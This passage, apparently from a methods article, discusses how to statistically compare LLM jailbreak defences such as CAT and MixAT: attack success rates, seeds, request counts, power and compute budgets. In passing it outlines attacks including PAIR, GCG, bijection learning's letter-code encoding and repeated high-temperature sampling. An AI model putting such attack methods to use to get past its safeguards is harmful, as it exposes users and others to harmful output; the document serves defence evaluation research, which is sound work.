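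| Chat model | At-least-one rate with CAT | At-least-one rate with MixAT |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 67.5% | 15.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 95.0% | 52.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 82.5% | 25.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.5% | 7.5% |

MixAT had the lower rate in all six rows, by at least 42.5 points. Each row uses a new training run of both methods, so the training seed and the chat model both vary across rows. Seed noise could not plausibly reverse all six results.

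MixAT's rate in the table also varied with the starting model. It was 52.5% on Mistral-7B and between 7.5% and 25% on the other five models, while all three seeds on Zephyr gave 12.5%. Zephyr and the Mistral chat model come from the same pretrained base, so the difference between them arose in the later training that turned that base into two chat models. The twin study held that stage constant apart from the seed.

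## How many requests, training runs and attack runs a comparison needs

A group comparing two defences has to divide its computing time between requests, training runs and attack runs. The best division depends on the size of the difference the group hopes to detect, how much each source of chance variation contributes, and how much computing time each run takes. It also depends on whether the group wants the average success rate over runs or the maximum, since the two change differently as the number of runs grows.

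### Average, worst run or at least one success

PAIR's three runs against the released CAT model succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of requests. A paper could report the average, 21.7%, or the most successful run, 42.5%. It could also report the share of requests on which at least one run succeeded, which is between 42.5% and 65%, depending on how much the successes overlap.

There is a good security argument for the two higher figures. An attacker needs only one harmful answer, can rerun a failed search, and can keep a prompt that works. The average therefore understates what a patient attacker would get.

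The highest success rate across runs tends to rise with the number of runs even if the model stays the same, while the average has no such bias. If success rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points and follow a normal distribution, the highest of three runs is on average 4.2 points above the mean, and the highest of ten is 7.7 points above it. A group that attacks its own defence three times and a rival's ten times would give itself an advantage of about 3.5 points. A worst-run or at-least-one rate therefore means little without the number of runs, which has to be the same for both methods.

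Nguyen and colleagues recommend matched response budgets for this reason, but add that attacks with equal numbers of answers can still use unequal amounts of computation, for example when one also calculates gradients. Beyer and colleagues suggest fixing either the attack budget or the success rate and comparing the other.

Taking the maximum makes sense only for choices that the attacker controls. An attacker can restart a search with new random numbers but can't make the developer retrain the model with an unlucky seed. A comparison of defences can therefore reasonably target the at-least-one rate over a fixed number of attack runs, averaged over training seeds. A developer may train several models and release the most robust one, but should then run new attacks on that model, because luck probably contributed to its original result.

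### Success across configurations

Attackers can also change an attack's settings. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose that papers list the success rate of every configuration they tried, the best and mean rates, and the "union coverage", which is the share of requests on which at least one configuration succeeded. They tested PAIR on 100 HarmBench requests in nine configurations, using each of its three published sets of instructions for the attacker model with one, two or three rounds. On Mistral-7B, the best configuration succeeded on 69% of requests, and the mean across all nine was 39.7%. With three rounds each, at least one of the three sets of instructions succeeded on 88% of requests.

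Maple and colleagues conclude that different instructions break different requests, but repeating one configuration would also have raised coverage, the share of requests broken at least once. With a single round, the three instruction sets succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests, and together they covered 48%. If the sets had succeeded independently of each other, each with the same chance on every request, they would have covered 49%. A fair control would run the best configuration three times and compare its coverage with that of the three different configurations.

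Another weakness of the mean is that it depends on which configurations the researchers include. The same paper tests bijection learning, an attack that teaches the target model a letter code through examples and then sends the request in that code. On Mistral-7B, the best of 36 configurations succeeded on 81% of requests and the mean was 15.9%, so the paper says the headline figure overstates typical performance fivefold. However, 15 of the 36 configurations never succeeded, and adding more like them would lower the mean further without making the attack less dangerous. The six that left every letter unchanged, and so hardly used a code, averaged 66%.

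The proposal is still useful for comparing defences, provided they are all tested against the same list of configurations. Maple and colleagues also point out that it adds little work when researchers have already run several configurations to choose the one they report.

### When the rates measure different things

More runs don't make two success rates comparable if the rates measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison on Llama-2-13B in which an attack that varies the decoding settings scored 89% and GCG scored 31%. The first attack collected 392 answers per request (eight from each of 49 settings) and a scoring model picked the most promising one, while GCG got only one answer per request. With 392 answers, even a request with a 1% chance of success per answer nearly always succeeds, so the gap is very little evidence of which attack is better.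 Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial that measures two-year survival under one treatment and three-year survival under another. A fairer test would let GCG try 392 of the suffixes from its 500 steps.

As a simple baseline, they also sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama-2-7B 50 times each, at the high temperature of 2, and got at least one answer judged harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, and some of the 83% may come from incoherent answers misjudged as harmful, but the result is a good reason to require any attack that uses many tries to beat plain repetition.

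The requests may also fail to test what they are meant to test. That earlier study had ten requests about political activities that were supposed to violate the providers' rules. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one clearly did, seven were borderline and two were harmless. Answering most of these requests is not a safety failure, so more runs would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

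### How many requests

An experiment's power is the probability that it detects a difference that really exists. Researchers commonly plan for 80% power with a 5% significance level. If each method faces its own random requests, and requests are the only source of chance, each method needs about

n = 7.85 × (p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)) / (p_A − p_B)²

requests, where p_A and p_B are the true success rates and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². Telling 20% from 10% takes about 200 requests per method. Telling 15% from 10% takes about 685, which is more than the 510 in all of HarmBench.

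Testing both methods on the same requests reduces these numbers, by an amount that depends on the correlation between the two methods' outcomes.

| True success rates | Different requests | Same requests, correlation 0.3 | Same requests, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | 80 | 55 | 40 |
| 30% and 20% | 290 | 205 | 145 |
| 20% and 10% | 200 | 140 | 100 |
| 15% and 10% | 685 | 480 | 345 |

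The 0.3 column is probably safer for planning. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the same Llama-2 model repeatedly, outcomes correlated at only 0.30 between runs, and outcomes from two differently trained models are unlikely to correlate more strongly than repeated runs on one model.

With 40 different requests per method, an experiment has about a 24% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 20% and 10%. The measured gap has to reach about 15 points to be statistically significant, so an experiment that detects the difference also exaggerates it. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) gave the same warning about language-processing research in general, where they found that underpowered experiments were common.

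Miller gives a version of the formula that also covers repeated answers to the same question. In his first example, two models' expected scores on each question are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and correlate at 0.5. He calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, but he uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference. His assumptions give 1/12, which reduces the number to about 727. His second example adds random variation in the answers. With the same correction, sampling ten answers instead of one to each of 198 questions reduces the smallest difference detectable with 80% power from about 13 points to 7.

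Comparing many methods further increases the number of requests needed. The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates sample sizes by formula, or by simulation when the models share requests, and tightens the significance threshold when a paper compares several pairs of models. For a new defence compared with five older ones, the strictest threshold falls from 5% to 1%, and the number of requests needed rises from 200 to about 300.

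All these figures are minimums, because they leave out variation between runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If the true standard error is twice the assumed one, a group would need four times as many requests to compensate. If the missing variation comes from training, more requests won't reduce it.

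### How many training seeds

If a group trains a method with S seeds and the success rates have an observed standard deviation s, the 95% confidence interval for the method's average success rate is the mean ± t × s/√S. The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution, which accounts for s being an estimate. For three seeds, t is 4.30, the value *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) uses in its three-seed comparison of model architectures.

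| Seeds | 95% interval for the mean | 95% interval for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ± 9.0 s | 0.4 to 32 times s |
| 3 | ± 2.5 s | 0.5 to 6.3 times s |
| 5 | ± 1.2 s | 0.6 to 2.9 times s |
| 10 | ± 0.7 s | 0.7 to 1.8 times s |

Three seeds give an imprecise estimate of the mean when results vary widely between seeds. The three MixAT models answered 75.1% of XSTest requests on average, with a standard deviation of 12.8 points. The 95% confidence interval for that mean runs from 43% to 107%, although the true rate cannot exceed 100%. With five seeds and the same standard deviation, the interval would be half as wide.

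When a paper compares several trained methods, pooling their variance estimates narrows the interval for each mean, if the methods can reasonably be assumed to vary about equally. With five methods and three seeds each, the interval shrinks from ± 2.5 to ± 1.3 standard deviations.

To compare two methods with 80% power, each needs about

S = 15.7 × σ²/δ² + 1

seeds, where δ is the true difference and σ is the standard deviation between complete runs, each with a new training and its own attack. The added 1 roughly corrects for having to estimate σ. With a standard deviation of 3 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes about seven seeds per method.

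| True difference | σ = 2 points | σ = 3 points | σ = 5 points | σ = 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 4 | 7 | 17 | 142 |
| 10 points | 3 | 3 | 6 | 37 |
| 20 points | 2 | 2 | 3 | 10 |

The σ in the first column is similar to the variation across safety-training seeds in the study by Chang and colleagues. The σ in the last column is similar to the variation in the at-least-one rate on CAT, which came from the attack alone. Nobody has measured σ well for a moderately robust defence, so a group has to guess it or run a pilot experiment.

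*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* does the same calculation for its fine-tuned model, with a standard deviation of about 4.4 points and a stricter target of 90% power. Detecting its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per version, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. Changing the seed made more difference than any change to the data or recipe that the paper tested.

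Claims about over-refusal may need even more seeds than claims about robustness. If XSTest scores vary between trainings by 12.8 points, as they did for MixAT, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 27 seeds per method. But XSTest requires no attack, only one answer per harmless request.

These seed counts also apply only to claims about the chosen requests. A claim about new requests has additional sampling error, so it needs more seeds for the same precision. Suppose the difference between two methods' average success varies across requests with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 240 requests, this adds a standard error of 1.3 points and raises the number of seeds needed to detect a 5-point difference from seven to about 13.

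### Dividing a fixed budget

When computing time is limited, should a group attack each trained model several times or train more models? Let S again be the number of trained models and R the number of attack runs on each. Write V_run for the variance between attack runs on one trained model with fixed requests. Leaving aside the choice of requests, the variance of the method's average is then

(V_train + V_run/R) / S

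Each trained model costs c_train + R × c_attack, so a budget B pays for S = B/(c_train + R × c_attack) models. Substituting this gives

(V_train + V_run/R) × (c_train + R × c_attack) / B

After multiplying out the brackets, only two terms depend on R. One is V_train × c_attack × R, which grows with R, and the other is V_run × c_train / R, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of attack runs per model is

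R = √((V_run/V_train) × (c_train/c_attack))

The budget doesn't appear in this formula. A richer group should train more models, not attack each one more often.

Training Zephyr-7B with MixAT takes four hours on two A100s, or about 8 GPU-hours. At the speed that *MIXAT* estimates for GCG, attacking 40 requests takes about 24 GPU-hours, three times as many as the training. If V_run and V_train are equal, the formula gives R = 0.6, so one attack run per trained model is best. A second run on the same model is a better use of GPU-hours only if V_run is more than six times V_train.

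For example, suppose that training and attack each have a standard deviation of 3 points. A budget of 160 GPU-hours allows these designs:

| Trained models | GCG runs per model | GPU-hours | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 160 | 1.9 points |
| 2 | 3 | 160 | 2.4 points |
| 1 | 6 | 152 | 3.2 points |

A group that already plans to run GCG five times needs only 32 more GPU-hours to run it on five separately trained models instead of one.

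More than one attack run per model is best when training takes a lot of compute or the attack's results vary widely. R2D2 takes about 128 GPU-hours to train, so with equal variances about two GCG runs per model are best. If an attack varies as much as the at-least-one rate did on CAT (15 points) and training varies by 3 points, about three runs per model are best even when the attack takes as much compute as GCG, and more are best when it takes less. One run per model doesn't make the average worse, but it leaves training variance and attack variance mixed together, so a group that wants to separate them has to attack at least some of its models twice.

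A group can also save compute by attacking each trained model on different requests instead of the same 40. For example, it can train six models and give each one 40 of the 240 HarmBench requests that *MIXAT* used for its larger test, with no overlap. This takes 192 GPU-hours, against 152 for one model attacked on all 240. At a success rate of 20%, with a training standard deviation of 3 points and no random variation shared across an attack run, the standard error is 2.9 points with six models and 4.0 with one. Attacking all six models on the same 40 requests would also take 192 GPU-hours but give a standard error of about 5 points, if half the variance in single outcomes comes from differences between requests.

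The two methods should use the same division of requests, so that each method A model is paired with a method B model tested on the same 40 requests. An ordinary t-test on the six paired differences is then enough, because those differences already include every source of random variation. The design is unsuitable for choosing which of the six models to release, since each is tested on only 40 requests.

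### How published advice compares

Monteuuis and colleagues advise averaging over at least three attack seeds, but they put more weight on reporting the judge's temperature and how many consecutive harmful verdicts count as a success. Three attack seeds are sensible for describing one released model, though they still leave an interval of ± 2.5 standard deviations. For comparing training methods, three attack runs are usually more informative when each one targets a separately trained model.

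Chang and colleagues recommend three base models for a comparison of pretraining texts. This reduces the standard error of a text's average failure rate from 3.44 points to 1.99, the expected factor of √3. The difference between two texts then has a standard error of 2.8 points, so the comparison has 80% power only for differences of about 8 points or more. In their data, the averages for the different texts had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. With that spread, only about one pair in nine would differ by 8 points or more, so three models would be too few to reliably distinguish most pairs of texts.

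The comparison is easier for defences that start from the same chat model. If only the 2.1-point variation from the safety-training seed remained, three seeds per method could be enough to detect a difference of about 5 points, provided the standard deviation was well known and there were enough requests. Counting on this for adversarial fine-tuning would be optimistic until someone has measured how much its results vary between runs.

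Beyer and colleagues want headline claims to use the full request set, with a small predefined subset for development. They acknowledge the risk that reviewers will come to accept results on the subset as sufficient. For a single trained model with a 20% success rate, going from 40 requests to 240 reduces the binomial standard error from 6.3 points to 2.6. A training standard deviation of 3 points is then the larger source of error, and spreading the 240 requests over several trained models addresses both.

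These recommendations are compatible because each concerns a different part of the variance. Following only one can leave the largest part unaddressed.

### Cost and large effects

Beyer and colleagues also present the opposing view, that requiring full request sets and many seeds would shut out groups with little computing time and slow down the testing of new ideas. GCG usually tries 256,000 candidates per request, each of which needs a forward pass (one evaluation of the model), and PAIR needs about 60,000 passes plus the judging. They also cite work showing that 100 well-chosen questions can approximate a model's score on a benchmark of more than 15,000.

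Large effects can also be detected despite a lot of noise. Over the six chat models on which *MIXAT* compares the two methods, MixAT's at-least-one rate was 62.5 points below CAT's on average, and a t-test on the six differences gives a 95% interval of 48 to 77 points. This interval reflects random variation in training and attacks as well as differences between chat models. It is based on only one set of 40 requests, but we don't need seven seeds per chat model to conclude that MixAT is more robust than CAT to these attacks. Three seeds were also enough in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, where retrained versions of the new architecture beat each of three alternatives with p-values below 0.005. They were enough because the gaps were several times the spread between seeds.

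Cost is a serious obstacle to using several seeds mainly when a paper compares many methods. For a single comparison, training two methods with seven seeds each and attacking every resulting model once with GCG on 40 requests takes about 450 GPU-hours, assuming each training run takes as long as MixAT's. That comes to roughly $670 at the price *MIXAT* gives, about $1.50 per A100-hour. The main table in *MIXAT* has 27 defended models, and running GCG alone on seven versions of each would take more than 4,500 GPU-hours, even if the larger models took no more GPU time to attack than Zephyr.

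A carefully chosen subset of questions saves time too, but only on the requests. It doesn't reduce the variation between trained models.

Beyer and colleagues also mention the argument that machine learning has often advanced despite noisy or flawed measurements, as image generation did. That may well be true of a field over several years, as other groups retry the better ideas and drop the rest, but it doesn't make a 5-point difference between two single runs more reliable for a developer choosing between them now.

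A reasonable compromise is to test every method once and repeat only the comparisons with close results. The group should fix the number of extra runs in advance and use only the new runs in the final test. Checking for significance after each of five equal batches and stopping at the first significant result raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 14%.

### A minimum report for three budgets

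The designs below use partners that share a set of 40 requests. They assume MixAT's training cost, one GCG run per trained model, a success rate of 15% for the better method, a correlation of 0.3 between partners' outcomes, and a standard deviation of 3 points between runs. For the large budget, they also assume that half the variance in single outcomes comes from differences between requests.

| | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
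|---|---|---|---|
| Trained models per method | 3 | 6 | 24 |
| Different requests in total | 120 | 240 | 240, each used on four models |
| GPU-hours per method | about 100 | about 190 | about 770 |
| Smallest difference detected with 80% power | about 30 points | about 13 points | about 6 points |

Doubling the small budget more than halves the detectable difference, mainly because three pairs give a poor estimate of the spread. Halving the detectable difference again takes four times as much computing. With a large budget, the analysis must also account for each request being used repeatedly, for example by resampling both the models and the requests.

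Researchers with little compute should report the result for every trained model, not just an average, and should claim a ranking only when the gap is very large. If they can train only one model for each of two methods, their conclusion applies to those two models and not to the methods. They should also publish the outcome for each request, the number of tries allowed, the attack settings, and the judge and its temperature, none of which takes extra computing time. They should run XSTest on every trained model, since it takes little compute and its scores may vary more than the attack success rates.

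With a medium budget, the group can include training variation in the interval it reports for the difference between the methods. It should also attack two or three of the models a second time to measure V_run, which others can use to plan their experiments. For each defence, it should check about 100 answers by hand for judge errors.

With a large budget, the next priority after these seeds is a second chat model and a different kind of attack, such as PAIR alongside GCG. A 6-point difference on Zephyr under one attack may reverse on Llama or under the other attack, however precisely it was measured.
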